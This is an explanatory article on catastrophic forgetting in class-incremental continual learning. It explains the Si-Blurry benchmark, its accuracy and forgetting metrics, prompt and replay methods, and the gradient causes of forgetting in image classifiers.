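# Catastrophic forgetting in class-incremental learning with blurred task boundaries: what prompts and memories achieve

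## What is catastrophic forgetting in class-incremental learning?

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of accuracy on earlier material caused by training on later material, and neural networks are prone to it. Suppose someone trains an image classifier until it can distinguish ten kinds of animal well, then trains it on ten kinds of vehicle without any more animal pictures. The classifier will then assign roughly ten of its twenty labels, those for vehicles, and will probably label a photograph of a horse "truck" or "tractor".

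The pattern in this invented example is common. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) reports that after plain continued training on a series of class groups, a network predicted classes from the earlier groups far less often than classes from the last one. The loss can be almost complete. In *Three types of incremental learning* (2022), van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias trained a small network on handwritten digits two at a time, five pairs in all, and then tested it on all ten digits. It scored 19.89%. A network that got the last pair entirely right and every other digit wrong would score about 20%, so its answers showed almost nothing of what it had learned about the first four pairs.

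The same network reached 98.17% when it received all ten digits together, so the forgetting comes from the order of the data, not a lack of capacity. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) also rules out lack of capacity, because a network that loses one body of material while learning another can learn both if the examples are interleaved.

The first demonstrations of catastrophic forgetting involved arithmetic. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen taught a network the 17 addition sums that contain a one, and then the 17 that contain a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the twos, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. Researchers had expected some interference, but Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that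 the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out. The forgetting was called "catastrophic" because people forget old associations only gradually when they learn competing ones. The suspected cause was that such a network stores everything it has learned in a single set of weights. Sharing weights lets the network generalise to new inputs, but it also means that adjusting them for new material disturbs the old.

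### Three types of incremental learning

Continual learning is learning from a stream of data whose make-up changes over time. Most experiments divide the stream into tasks, which are segments that each have their own mix of classes. Van de Ven and colleagues distinguish three types of problem by what the network receives at test time and what it has to work out. In their example, a network first learns cats and dogs, then cows and horses.

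In task-incremental learning, every test image comes with the identity of its task, so the model only has to choose among that task's classes. If one task is cats and dogs and another is cows and horses, the model never has to tell a cat from a cow. A designer can give each task its own output layer or even its own network, and using separate networks prevents forgetting entirely.

In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same while the inputs change, as when a system learns to recognise the same objects indoors and then outdoors. The network gets no task label but does not need one, because every task has the same possible answers.

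In class-incremental learning, new classes arrive in groups, and the network must classify each image among all the classes seen so far, without information about which group the image belongs to. It must distinguish cats from cows even if the two never appeared in the same stage of training.

Van de Ven and colleagues ran all three on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, which they split into ten tasks of ten classes.

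| Type | Task label at test time | Possible answers per image | Accuracy, tasks in sequence | Accuracy, all data together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | yes | 10 | 61.43% | 78.78% |
| Domain-incremental | no | 10 | 18.42% | 46.85% |
| Class-incremental | no | 100 | 7.71% | 49.78% |

Accuracy drops down the table partly because picking one class out of a hundred is harder than picking one out of ten, which is separate from forgetting. The last column shows the size of this effect. But sequential training keeps more than three quarters of the attainable accuracy when the task label is given, and less than a sixth in the class-incremental case.

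Elastic weight consolidation tries to preserve old knowledge by penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It reached 76.34% accuracy with task labels, close to the ceiling, but only 8.24% in class-incremental learning, barely better than doing nothing. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that this is because preserving what the network learned about cats versus dogs doesn't help it tell cats from cows, a distinction it never learned. "Forgetting" is therefore a slightly loose name for the problem, which includes both accuracy the network lost and accuracy it never had. They suspect that a network can learn such distinctions only by seeing old examples again during training, or by comparing each test image with a stored template for every class.

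### Offline and online training

Experiments also differ in how often the network can train on each image. In offline training, all of the current task's data is available, and the network can train on it any number of times. The CIFAR-100 runs above were offline. With 5,000 training images per task and 5,000 batches of 256, the network trained on each image about 256 times. In online learning, each image arrives once, in a small batch, and can be used again later only if it was stored.

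The use of "online" varies slightly. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning*, Soutif–Cormerais, Carta and colleagues feed their networks ten new images at a time and make three training passes over each CIFAR-100 batch. This still counts as online because the batch does not come back. They also expect the model to be usable after every update, which rules out methods that need a long retraining session before they can make predictions.

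A low score on an online benchmark is not by itself a measure of forgetting, because online training lowers accuracy even when there is nothing to forget. As a baseline, Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-100 stream so that classes no longer came in groups, and their network reached only 35.3% accuracy. With the classes in groups and a store of 2,000 past images to rehearse, it reached 28.2%. The order of the classes therefore accounts for about seven points of the shortfall from 100%, and most of the rest arises because the network has not had enough training.

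### The parts of a classifier

An image classifier has a backbone, which turns an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector, and an output layer, which turns the feature vector into a score for each class. The output layer holds one weight vector per class. Multiplying a class's weight vector with the feature vector, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the class's raw score, or logit (many output layers also add a constant for each class). The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities. If z_c is the logit of class c, its probability is

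p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over all classes. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the correct class is the one with logit 2, the loss is about 0.41; if it is the one with logit 0, the loss is about 2.41 and the weights change much more.

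Because every class's logit appears in the denominator, lowering one raises the probability of the other classes. In the animals-and-vehicles case, the network can therefore make "truck" more probable by raising the truck logit or by lowering the horse logit. While no horse examples arrive, nothing in the loss penalizes lowering the horse logit, so the network can start to forget horses.

Most recent work on this problem uses a vision transformer (ViT) as its backbone. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the ViT in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The model divides an image into square patches. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and the model adds a learned vector, called a position embedding, to encode the patch's position. The model also adds a class token,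 which does not represent any patch, to the sequence. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and the class token's final state serves as the feature vector. The commonly used ViT-Base has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 86 million parameters.

Within each layer, tokens exchange information through attention. Every token produces three vectors by learned linear maps: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of all tokens, and a softmax turns the results into weights that add up to one. The token's new content is the average of all the values under those weights. Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?*, write this as

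Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √D) V,

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and D is the length of the vectors. Dividing by √D keeps the comparisons from growing with that length. Anything that adds a key and a value to the list can therefore change what every token takes in, and so change the feature vector, without touching the learned maps. Prompts exploit exactly this opening.

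Pretraining means training the backbone on a large collection of images before the stream begins. One standard collection, ImageNet-21k, has 14 million images in 21,000 classes. Freezing the backbone means keeping its pretrained parameters fixed while training only the output layer and perhaps some small additions. For a hundred classes and 768-number features, the output layer has 76,800 weights, less than a thousandth of the size of ViT-Base. A frozen backbone cannot forget, because it gives the same image the same feature vector throughout the stream. The pretraining images may also already cover a class that is new to the stream, which makes the task easier than the word "new" suggests.

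Forgetting can still occur in the layers that continue to train. Van de Ven and colleagues also pretrained and froze the lower, convolutional layers in their CIFAR-100 experiment, but accuracy after sequential training was still only 7.71%.

### Memories and prompts

A memory method keeps information from earlier parts of the stream: images, feature statistics or a prototype of each class (normally the mean feature vector of its images). It mixes the stored images into later training batches, which is called replay, or uses the prototypes and statistics so that new images are still compared with old classes.

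A prompt method freezes a pretrained transformer and learns a prompt, a short set of extra vectors that changes the transformer's output features. Many such methods learn a pool of prompts, each with its own learned key, and choose prompts for each image by comparing the image's feature vector with the keys.

The survey *Class-incremental learning* (2020) found that a network still clearly favoured the classes of its most recent task even when it rehearsed stored images from earlier tasks.

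### Streams without clean breaks

The experiments described so far divide a finished dataset into groups of classes and present one group after another. Each class is then disjoint, meaning that all its training images fall within one task. Van de Ven and colleagues, in their 2024 chapter, defend this arrangement as a convenient way to study one aspect of continual learning at a time, but grant that it misses much of how real data change. They describe the alternative as a stream in which each image comes from task t with probability π_t, and these probabilities may shift from one image to the next. With clean boundaries, one π_t equals 1 and the rest equal 0 until the task switches. In a task-free stream, the probabilities can change gradually, and an old task can return.

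The difference matters because some methods use a task boundary as the signal to update their memory or save a copy of the network, and a drifting stream has no such signal. Knowing when the tasks change is different from knowing which task an image belongs to, and a method can depend on either.

Product listings in an online shop are an example of such a stream. In *Rainbow Memory*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2021) consider a service that sorts newly listed products into categories from the sellers' photographs. Sellers list more swimsuits in summer and more padded jackets in winter, but they list some of both all year. Bang and colleagues call the disjoint set-up artificial and argue that it exaggerates forgetting because a class never reappears after its task ends.

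Seeing a few old examples ought to help, but how much may depend on how long a class is absent between appearances. *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025) examined streams in which classes recur, and found that networks trained with the ordinary loss over all classes forgot each class roughly in proportion to how long ago it had last appeared. The shop's classifier could be poor at padded jackets by August even though a few had come in since March.

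Real data streams are also irregular. In *Online Class Incremental Learning on Stochastic Blurry Task Boundary*, Moon, Park and colleagues plotted a year of search volumes from NAVER, a South Korean search engine, and found that the number of active classes rose and fell without a regular pattern. They built the Si-Blurry benchmark to imitate this. It mixes disjoint classes with blurry ones, whose images are mostly in one task, with the rest spread across the others.

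## How does Si-Blurry blur task boundaries and score a model?

Si-Blurry grew out of several earlier benchmarks, each of which relaxed some restriction of disjoint tasks. The simplest exchanges a fixed share of images between tasks. Aljundi and colleagues (2019), *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) and *Rainbow Memory* (Bang and colleagues) all used this kind of arrangement. *CBA* (2023) calls it Blurry-K, where K% of one task's training data may appear in other tasks. If one task has 1,000 pictures of animals, another has 1,000 of vehicles, and K is 10, then 100 animal pictures move into the vehicle task and 100 vehicle pictures move the other way.

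If this exchange puts a few images of every class into every task, the network is trained on all the classes during the first task, and no new ones appear later. Moon and colleagues consider this unrealistic because new classes turn up all the time in practice.

*Online Continual Learning on Class Incremental Blurry Task Configuration with Anytime Inference* (Koh, Kim and colleagues, 2022) brought new classes back with a benchmark called i-Blurry. It has two settings: N, the percentage of classes that are disjoint, and M, which controls how much the remaining classes mix. Setting N to 100 gives ordinary disjoint tasks, and setting it to 0 makes every class blurry. The usual choice is N = 50 and M = 10. With a hundred classes and five tasks, each task then introduces ten disjoint classes and holds most of the images of ten blurry ones.

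M is usually a percentage, but *Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax* (2023) describes an i-Blurry stream in which M is a number of images. Each blurry class has M images in every task other than its home task, and the rest in its home task. With 500 images per class, ten tasks and M = 10, a class has 410 images in its home task and 90, or 18%, in the others. Two experiments with the same "50-10" label can therefore differ in how blurry they are.

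Every task in i-Blurry has the same number of classes, although Mi, Kong and colleagues had already defined a more general setting, generalized class-incremental learning, in 2020. *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists three properties of this general setting: the number of classes can differ between tasks, a class can appear in several tasks, and the classes within a task can have different numbers of images. Mi and colleagues set no limit on how often a model may train on each image.

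Si-Blurry combines this freedom with online learning. Moon and colleagues objected that every i-Blurry task brings the same number of new classes, in the same proportion to the blurry ones, so they made both numbers random. *CLIP model is an Efficient Online Lifelong Learner* (2024) points out that i-Blurry is the special case of Si-Blurry in which the proportion stays constant.

| Setting | New classes after the first task | Classes that return | Class counts per task |
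|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint tasks | yes | none | usually equal |
| Blurry-K | no | all | equal |
| i-Blurry | yes | the blurry ones | equal |
| Generalized class-incremental | possible | possible | can vary |
| Si-Blurry | yes | the blurry ones | random |

### Building the stream

Si-Blurry takes an ordinary dataset and decides the order in which its training images arrive. For T tasks, the procedure is as follows.

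1. Pick a fraction m of the classes at random to be disjoint. The rest are blurry. This fraction is the disjoint class ratio, 50% by default.
2. Divide the disjoint classes among the T tasks at random, in unequal numbers. Do the same separately with the blurry classes. Every class now has a home task.
3. Take a fraction n of the blurry classes' images at random and put them into a common pool. This fraction is the blurry sample ratio, 10% by default. All other images stay in their home tasks.
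4. Shuffle the pool and distribute its images over the tasks at random.

Task t then contains

X_t = D_t ∪ B_t ∪ S_t,

where D_t holds the images of its disjoint classes, B_t holds the images of its blurry classes that stayed at home, and S_t holds the images it received from the pool.

Park and colleagues describe the same procedure as Moon and colleagues, and so do Kang and colleagues. The documentation of the published code, *Si-Blurry* (2023), gives the same default values but calls the second setting the "blurry class ratio". That must be a slip, since 50% disjoint classes and 10% blurry ones would leave 40% of the classes in neither group. The documentation also warns that the program assumes every class has the same number of images. CIFAR-100 meets this condition, but ImageNet-R, which Moon and colleagues also use, does not, so its true proportions may differ from the nominal ones.

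CIFAR-100 has 500 training images in each of its 100 classes. By default, 50 classes are disjoint and 50 are blurry, so each group has 25,000 images. The pool takes 10% of the blurry images, which is 2,500, or 5% of the training set. If each pooled image is equally likely to land in any of five tasks, about a fifth of them return to their home task, and only about 2,000 of the 50,000 training images end up in a different one. A typical blurry class then has about 460 images in its home task and about 10 in each of the other four.

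The random class counts change the stream more than the scattered images do. One possible draw, invented for illustration, looks like this:

| Task | Disjoint classes | Blurry classes at home | Images (approx.) | Classes seen so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 12 | 12,900 | 64 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2,900 | 67 |
| 3 | 9 | 15 | 11,750 | 76 |
| 4 | 17 | 6 | 11,700 | 93 |
| 5 | 7 | 15 | 10,750 | 100 |

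The second task is less than a quarter the size of the first. It has 500 images of each of its three disjoint classes, about 460 of each of its two home classes, and about 10 of each of the other 48 blurry classes. A batch of 32 would have about 27 images from these first five classes and about five from the other 48. Moon and colleagues call a blurry class "major" in its home task and "minor" elsewhere.

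The last column shows that Si-Blurry keeps part of the old side effect. The first task almost certainly contains at least one image of every blurry class, so by its end the model has seen 64 of the 100 classes, 38 of them only about ten times each. All classes introduced later are disjoint.

Moon and colleagues use CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet (100,000 training images in 200 classes) and ImageNet-R (30,000 images in 200 classes). ImageNet-R consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, which makes it harder for a network pretrained on photographs. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FlyPrompt*, replace Tiny-ImageNet with CUB-200, which has about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species. That is only about 60 images per class, including test images, so a minor class may appear once in a task or not at all. *From Offline to Online Memory-Free and Task-Free Continual Learning via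 Fine-Grained Hypergradients* (2025) also applies the published code, with the same two settings, to CIFAR-100, ImageNet-R and CUB.

The benchmark determines the order of the images but not how a model trains on them. Moon and colleagues use batches of 32, while Yan and colleagues use batches of 64 and update the model three times on each batch. Their scores are therefore not directly comparable.

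### Three scores

Si-Blurry results normally come as two accuracies, and some papers add a forgetting score. Kang and colleagues define all three. Let R_{i,j} be the accuracy on task j's data after the model has trained through task i. Final accuracy is

A_last = (1/T) Σ_j R_{T,j},

the average over all tasks at the end of the stream. The forgetting score is

F_last = (1/T) Σ_j (max_i R_{i,j} − R_{T,j}),

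the average fall from each task's best accuracy to its accuracy at the end. Anytime accuracy uses checkpoints at regular intervals, whether or not a task has just ended. If there are L checkpoints and a_l is the accuracy at checkpoint l on everything seen by then,

A_auc = (1/L) Σ_l a_l.

The subscript stands for "area under the curve", because the average corresponds to the area under a plot of accuracy against the number of images seen.

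The following results are invented for a stream of three disjoint tasks, each with the same number of classes and two checkpoints. All entries are percentages.

| Checkpoint | Task 1 classes | Task 2 classes | Task 3 classes | All classes seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of task 1 | 80 | – | – | 80 |
| End of task 1 | 90 | – | – | 90 |
| Middle of task 2 | 76 | 60 | – | 68 |
| End of task 2 | 70 | 80 | – | 75 |
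| Middle of task 3 | 64 | 68 | 54 | 62 |
| End of task 3 | 60 | 65 | 85 | 70 |

Final accuracy is the average of the last row's three tasks, (60 + 65 + 85) / 3 = 70%. Accuracy has fallen from its best by 30 points on task 1, 15 on task 2 and 0 on task 3, so F_last is 45 / 3 = 15 points. Anytime accuracy is the average of the last column, 445 / 6 ≈ 74.2%. With checkpoints only at the ends of tasks, it would be higher, at 78.3%, because the model does worse in the middle of tasks 2 and 3, when it has forgotten some old material and has not yet learned the new.

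Koh and colleagues introduced anytime accuracy because a model in use has to answer queries during a task as well as after it. A method that learns mainly from its memory when a task ends can score well at the end of every task but poorly in between. They give Rainbow Memory as an example, and it shows the same gap on Si-Blurry. In Moon and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs with 2,000 stored images, Rainbow Memory finished at 65.51% but had an anytime accuracy of only 53.27%. Plain replay had a much smaller gap, finishing at 71.81% with an anytime accuracy of 69.86%.

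Anytime accuracy therefore depends on the interval between checkpoints. Koh and colleagues leave this interval as a setting in their code, so papers need to state it. Yan and colleagues report an interval of 1,000 batches, but CIFAR-100 has only about 780 batches of 64 images, so the first checkpoint would fall after the end of the stream. They probably mean 1,000 images, which would give 50 checkpoints.

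An anytime score on Si-Blurry also penalises a model for errors on classes it has barely trained on. In the five-task draw above, 38 of the 64 classes seen by the end of the first task have only about ten training images each. A model can therefore score poorly early on and improve as those classes reach their home tasks. Its final accuracy can then exceed its anytime accuracy even if it has forgotten a good deal.

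Blurring also complicates the other two scores, because averaging over tasks gives every task the same weight, however many classes it has. If task 1 in the invented example had 40 classes and the other two had 10 each, the model's final accuracy over all 60 classes would be 65%, while A_last by the formula would still be 70%. Task sizes in Si-Blurry are random, so the two calculations will generally give different results.

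A blurry class belongs to several tasks at once, so it is unclear which data to use when measuring how much of a task has been forgotten. In *Supplementary Materials for Online Class Incremental Learning on Stochastic Blurry Task Boundary*, Moon and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how far each class falls from its own best accuracy, which raises the forgetting score. Suppose a task contains horses and dogs. Accuracy on horses goes from 90% to 70% and then 60%, while accuracy on dogs goes from 70% to 90% and then 60%. Each class has fallen 30 points from its best, but the task has fallen only 20, because the average of the two never exceeded 80%. For DualPrompt, a prompt method, on CIFAR-100, Moon and colleagues report a forgetting score of 40.35 points by class, and Kang and colleagues report 35.12 by task. The two papers give the same anytime accuracy for DualPrompt to two decimal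 places, so the difference in forgetting may come entirely from measuring by class rather than by task.

In a later paper, *Online Boundary-Free Continual Learning by Scheduled Data Prior* (2023), Koh and colleagues also found the usual measure hard to apply without task boundaries and proposed one based on information theory. Papers on Si-Blurry have continued to use the older kind.

Moon and colleagues warn in the supplement that a low forgetting score (F_last) can also mean that a model learned little in the first place. F_last is therefore useful only alongside final accuracy (A_last). In their CIFAR-100 results, fine-tuning the whole network without any protection against forgetting had a lower forgetting score than the prompt method L2P (45.11 versus 55.46), but its final accuracy was 10.42%, compared with 41.63% for L2P.

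### Does the randomness make the benchmark harder?

Moon and colleagues compared i-Blurry with Si-Blurry on CIFAR-100, using five runs of each of three methods. CLIB (by Koh and colleagues) and a version of MVP (Moon and colleagues' own prompt method) replayed 2,000 stored images, while DualPrompt stored none.

| Method | Stored images | i-Blurry A_last, average (range) | Si-Blurry A_last, average (range) |
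|---|---|---|---|
| CLIB | 2,000 | 72.12% (71.86–72.56) | 72.09% (71.78–72.91) |
| MVP with replay | 2,000 | 84.44% (83.68–84.69) | 84.42% (83.80–84.89) |
| DualPrompt | none | 64.90% (62.57–67.51) | 56.82% (53.68–61.68) |

DualPrompt scores about eight points lower on Si-Blurry than on i-Blurry, and its best run on Si-Blurry is worse than its worst run on i-Blurry. The two replay methods hardly change. Moon and colleagues take the declines as a sign that Si-Blurry is more complex and realistic than i-Blurry, but the table shows a sizable decline for only one of the three methods.

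Stored images may protect a model from an uneven stream, because replay puts images of other classes back into the batches when a task is short or dominated by a few classes. The comparison cannot confirm this, since DualPrompt differs from the other two in more than its lack of a memory. Running DualPrompt with stored images on both benchmarks would help, but Moon and colleagues report such a run only for Si-Blurry.

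The random draw also matters within Si-Blurry. In the supplement, Moon and colleagues found that the training images were spread fairly evenly over the tasks in MVP's best run and concentrated in a few tasks in its worst. This comparison of two streams is only suggestive, but it fits DualPrompt's losses.

A method can therefore score well because of a lucky draw. L2P's final accuracy on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 12.73 points over five runs, which is larger than the difference between many of the methods that papers compare. Yan and colleagues run every method with the same five random seeds, which makes the comparison depend less on luck.

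### Do methods exploit hidden task switches?

A model in Si-Blurry is not supposed to have access to when the task changes. But the program that generates the stream tracks the task number, and nothing prevents a method's code from reading it. Several prompt methods keep a separate set of prompts for each task and start a new set whenever the task number changes. If this timing helps them, their scores overstate how well they would do on a stream without task numbers.

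Yan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with their own FlyPrompt, MVP, and Kang and colleagues' MISA. They ran each method in two conditions, starting new prompts either at every task switch or after a fixed number of images, regardless of the tasks. The table gives final accuracy for cases where both conditions used the same number of prompt sets.

| Tasks | Fixed interval | MVP: at switches / fixed | MISA: at switches / fixed | FlyPrompt: at switches / fixed |
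|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 images | 63.22 / 63.22 | 80.75 / 81.73 | 86.76 / 85.78 |
| 10 | 5,000 images | 61.13 / 60.80 | 80.22 / 80.18 | 84.87 / 84.03 |
| 20 | 2,500 images | 56.87 / 56.86 | 77.98 / 77.70 | 81.98 / 81.13 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the switches offer no measurable benefit. That seems right for MVP and MISA, but the switches probably help FlyPrompt slightly. Its losses of 0.8 to 1.0 points are each comparable to the variation between runs, but they occur in all three cases. On the five-task stream, FlyPrompt loses 2.3 points if it starts new prompts every 2,500 images, although it then also has four times as many prompt sets to train on the same data. Neither loss would change its rank among the three methods.

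The fixed interval is also not fully independent of the tasks. When CIFAR-100 is split into five tasks, each has 10,000 images on average, so a new set every 10,000 images will sometimes begin close to a real switch. This is less of a problem in the runs with shorter intervals, where MVP and MISA did about as well.

Yan and colleagues add that the task number stops corresponding to changes in the data as the disjoint class ratio approaches zero, but this also depends on the blurry sample ratio. With no disjoint classes and that ratio at its default, at least 90% of the images would still arrive in their home task, and the mix of classes would still change sharply at each switch. The default stream also has fairly abrupt boundaries, with some images on either side arriving outside their home task.

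Knowing which classes belong to the current task is stronger boundary information than knowing when the task starts. Kang and colleagues tried two rules for leaving classes out of the training loss, so that the model does not lower their scores while they are absent. A batch mask leaves out classes missing from the current batch and requires no knowledge of tasks. A task-level mask leaves out classes missing from the whole current task, so it requires a list of that task's classes. On ImageNet-R, with batches of 32 and no stored images, anytime accuracy was 45.59% with the batch mask and 48.71% with the task-level mask. The size of the gain is uncertain because the task-level result has a standard deviation of 3.57 points. Kang and colleagues use the batch mask for their main results, but a method that used the task-level mask without reporting it could gain an advantage.

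### Errors in the published figures

Some of Moon and colleagues' numbers appear to be copying mistakes. Their main results list the same final accuracy for fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, 10.42% with a standard deviation of 4.92. Two datasets with different numbers of classes are very unlikely to produce the same two figures to the second decimal. The supplement repeats both figures next to other CIFAR-100 results, so the Tiny-ImageNet entry is more likely to be wrong.

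The results for different blurry sample ratios contain another repetition, since MVP's anytime and final accuracy at 50% (70.58% and 59.47%) are identical to DualPrompt's at 30%, as are the standard deviations. MVP's apparent lead of 9.5 points in final accuracy over DualPrompt at 50% is therefore unreliable. The supplement also lists the same forgetting score, 15.45 with a standard deviation of 0.94, for both CLIB with 500 stored images and plain replay with 2,000. None of these entries affects the comparison of prompt methods at the default settings.

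Later papers repeat some of Moon and colleagues' results. Kang and colleagues report the same fine-tuning results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Yan and colleagues' fine-tuning results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R also match to the second decimal, even though their batch size and number of updates differ. Yan and colleagues almost certainly reused the old numbers, so their table compares baselines from one training set-up with methods from another.

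## Why are earlier classes lost, and does blurring make it worse?

A network can make "truck" more probable by lowering its score for "horse", and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss gives the size of this effect. Putting the softmax into −log p_y gives

L = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j),

where y is the correct class. The derivative with respect to the logit of class c is then

∂L/∂z_c = p_c − 1 for the correct class, and p_c for every other class.

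Training moves each logit against its gradient. The correct class's logit rises in proportion to 1 − p_c, where p_c is the model's current probability for that class. Every other class's logit falls in proportion to that class's current probability, whether or not the batch contains any images of it.

Suppose a network that already classifies horses well is given its first images of trucks and tractors. It has no good weights for these new classes yet, so a picture of a truck gets a logit of 2 for horse, 1 for truck and 0 for tractor.

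| Class | In the current data? | Logit | Probability | Gradient | Logit after a step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | no | 2 | 0.665 | +0.665 | 1.335 |
| Truck (correct) | yes | 1 | 0.245 | −0.755 | 1.755 |
| Tractor | yes | 0 | 0.090 | +0.090 | −0.090 |

The horse logit falls about seven times as far as the tractor logit, although no horse is present.

The change is right for this picture, which doesn't show a horse, but it does harm because the same weights also score horse pictures. If g is the feature vector of the truck picture and η the step size, the update subtracts η p_horse g from the horse weights. For a horse picture with feature vector h, this lowers the horse logit by η p_horse (g · h), while the update to the truck weights raises the truck logit by η (1 − p_truck)(g · h). Both changes reduce the horse logit relative to the truck logit. The damage is greatest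 when the network mistakes the new images for the old class and the two have similar features.

An experiment in *CBA* fits this. *CBA* trained a network with replay on CIFAR-10, two classes at a time, and swapped the last two tasks, so that frogs and horses came either before or after ships and trucks. Accuracy on the first task's classes changed differently in the two orders, although the number of classes and images at each point was the same. If the experiment otherwise kept the dataset's usual order, the first task was airplanes and cars, and trucks would have lowered accuracy on those classes more than frogs.

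In ordinary shuffled training, horse pictures counter this downward push, each raising the horse logit in proportion to 1 − p_horse. If the output layer has an added constant for each class, the two pushes balance only when a class's average predicted probability equals its share of the training images. When a class no longer appears in those images, its share is zero, so its predicted probability keeps falling toward zero, though ever more slowly.

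A batch mask stops training from lowering the scores of classes absent from the current batch. Removing it cut final accuracy from 87.53% to 51.81% in Park and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs on Si-Blurry. That drop is the largest measured for any single cause of forgetting in these experiments.

### Features that move

The same gradient reaches the backbone if the backbone is trainable. Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2021), in *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, write the gradient with respect to the feature vector as W(p − y), where W holds the output weights of all classes, p the probabilities and y a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. For the truck picture this comes to

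0.665 w_horse − 0.755 w_truck + 0.090 w_tractor.

A gradient descent step on a truck image moves the image's features away from the classifier's weights for horses and towards those for trucks. The backbone can only do this by changing layers that also process horses, so the features of horse images move too, which is called feature drift.

Caccia and colleagues found that under ordinary replay, the features of the old classes moved sharply within a few updates of a task switch, even though they already formed tidy clusters. After 100 updates, the old classes' output weights (called class prototypes in the paper, though they are learned weights and not mean features) lay far from the features of their own images. The network recovered only when it had a large store of past images.

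A further experiment tested whether the push on old classes was responsible for the forgetting. The loss on incoming images pulled images of the same class together and pushed those of different classes apart. When this loss could push against the old classes, final accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 stored images per class was 28.5%. When it could push only against classes in the incoming batch, accuracy was 41.9%, and the forgetting score fell from 56.7 to 33.6 points. The replay method ER-ACE applies the same restriction to the cross-entropy loss.

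Freezing the backbone stops this drift for a plain classifier but only partly for a prompt method, because training a shared prompt changes the features of every class that uses it.

### Unequal weights and rare classes

The logit of a class depends on the length of its weight vector as well as its direction. Without the added constant,

z_c = ‖w_c‖ ‖g‖ cos θ_c,

where θ_c is the angle between the weights and the features. Suppose an old class has weights of length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with some image, and a newer class has weights of length 1.5 and a cosine of 0.6. The old class is the better match, but the newer one wins by 0.9 to 0.8 before multiplying by the length of g.

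Park and colleagues plotted these lengths for the disjoint classes of a Si-Blurry stream and found that classes from early in the stream tended to have shorter weights. Scoring by cosine alone, which removes the effect of length, raised their final accuracy from 82.37% to 87.53%. Both runs used the batch mask, so this improvement is in addition to any gain from the mask. Length may not explain all of the improvement, because the change also altered the scale of the logits.

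Imbalance between rare and frequent classes is another cause. According to Moon and colleagues, the few images of a minor class contribute little to a batch's average loss, while the network keeps training on major classes it already knows well. In the five-task stream sketched earlier, the first task has about 12,900 images, or some 400 batches of 32. A blurry class that mainly belongs to another task has about ten images among them, so it appears in at most ten or so batches and is missing from about 390. Each batch without the class lowers its logit only slightly, because the network already gives an unfamiliar class little probability. The network has mostly failed to learn such a class rather than forgotten it, but both problems lower the accuracy score.

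Replay also creates an imbalance, because the network trains on only a few stored images of each old class alongside a stream of new ones. In *CBA*, a network with 500 stored CIFAR-10 images ended with 78.48% accuracy on its newest two classes and 28.27% on its first two. On CIFAR-100 with 5,000 stored images, it reached 64.01% on the newest ten classes and no more than 22.84% on any earlier group.

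Unequal class frequencies don't seem to explain all of the forgetting, because balancing them does not remove the abrupt movement of features at a switch. Caccia and colleagues tested this by replaying more images as the stream went on, so that every class was equally frequent in training on average. With 20 stored images per class, plain replay scored 21.0% with balancing and 26.7% without it. However, balancing also repeats the same few stored images more often, so the network may overfit them.

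Forgetting also happens between batches within a single task. In the first task of the sketched stream, a disjoint class makes up about 4% of the images, so roughly 28% of the batches contain none of it, and training on each of those lowers the model's score for that class. In the small second task, a disjoint class makes up about 17% of the images and is missing from fewer than one batch in 200. Offline training has the same gaps, but later passes over shuffled data make up for them. Moon and colleagues point out that online training has no later pass, and they argue that Si-Blurry makes the problem worse because its batches are more varied.

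### Where the damage lies

Two simple baselines from Moon and colleagues, neither of which stores images, help show where in the network earlier classes are lost. Fine-tuning trains the whole pretrained network on the stream, while linear probing freezes the backbone and trains only the output layer.

| Baseline | CIFAR-100 anytime | CIFAR-100 final | ImageNet-R final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 19.71% | 10.42% | 2.29% |
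| Frozen backbone, trained output layer | 49.69% | 23.07% | 16.87% |

The five tasks average about 20 CIFAR-100 classes each, so a model that classified the last task perfectly and got everything else wrong would score around 20%. Fine-tuning scores lower than that. Freezing the backbone eliminates feature drift, yet final accuracy is only about 13 points higher than with fine-tuning.

The frozen features can support much higher accuracy. Yan and colleagues tested a variant of RanPAC, which calculates its output layer in one step from feature statistics accumulated over the stream. With a frozen backbone, it reached 77.65% on the same benchmark. The comparison with linear probing is not exact, because RanPAC first expands the features with a fixed random projection, which helps it separate classes. Still, most of linear probing's loss must come from the way gradient steps train its output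 layer.

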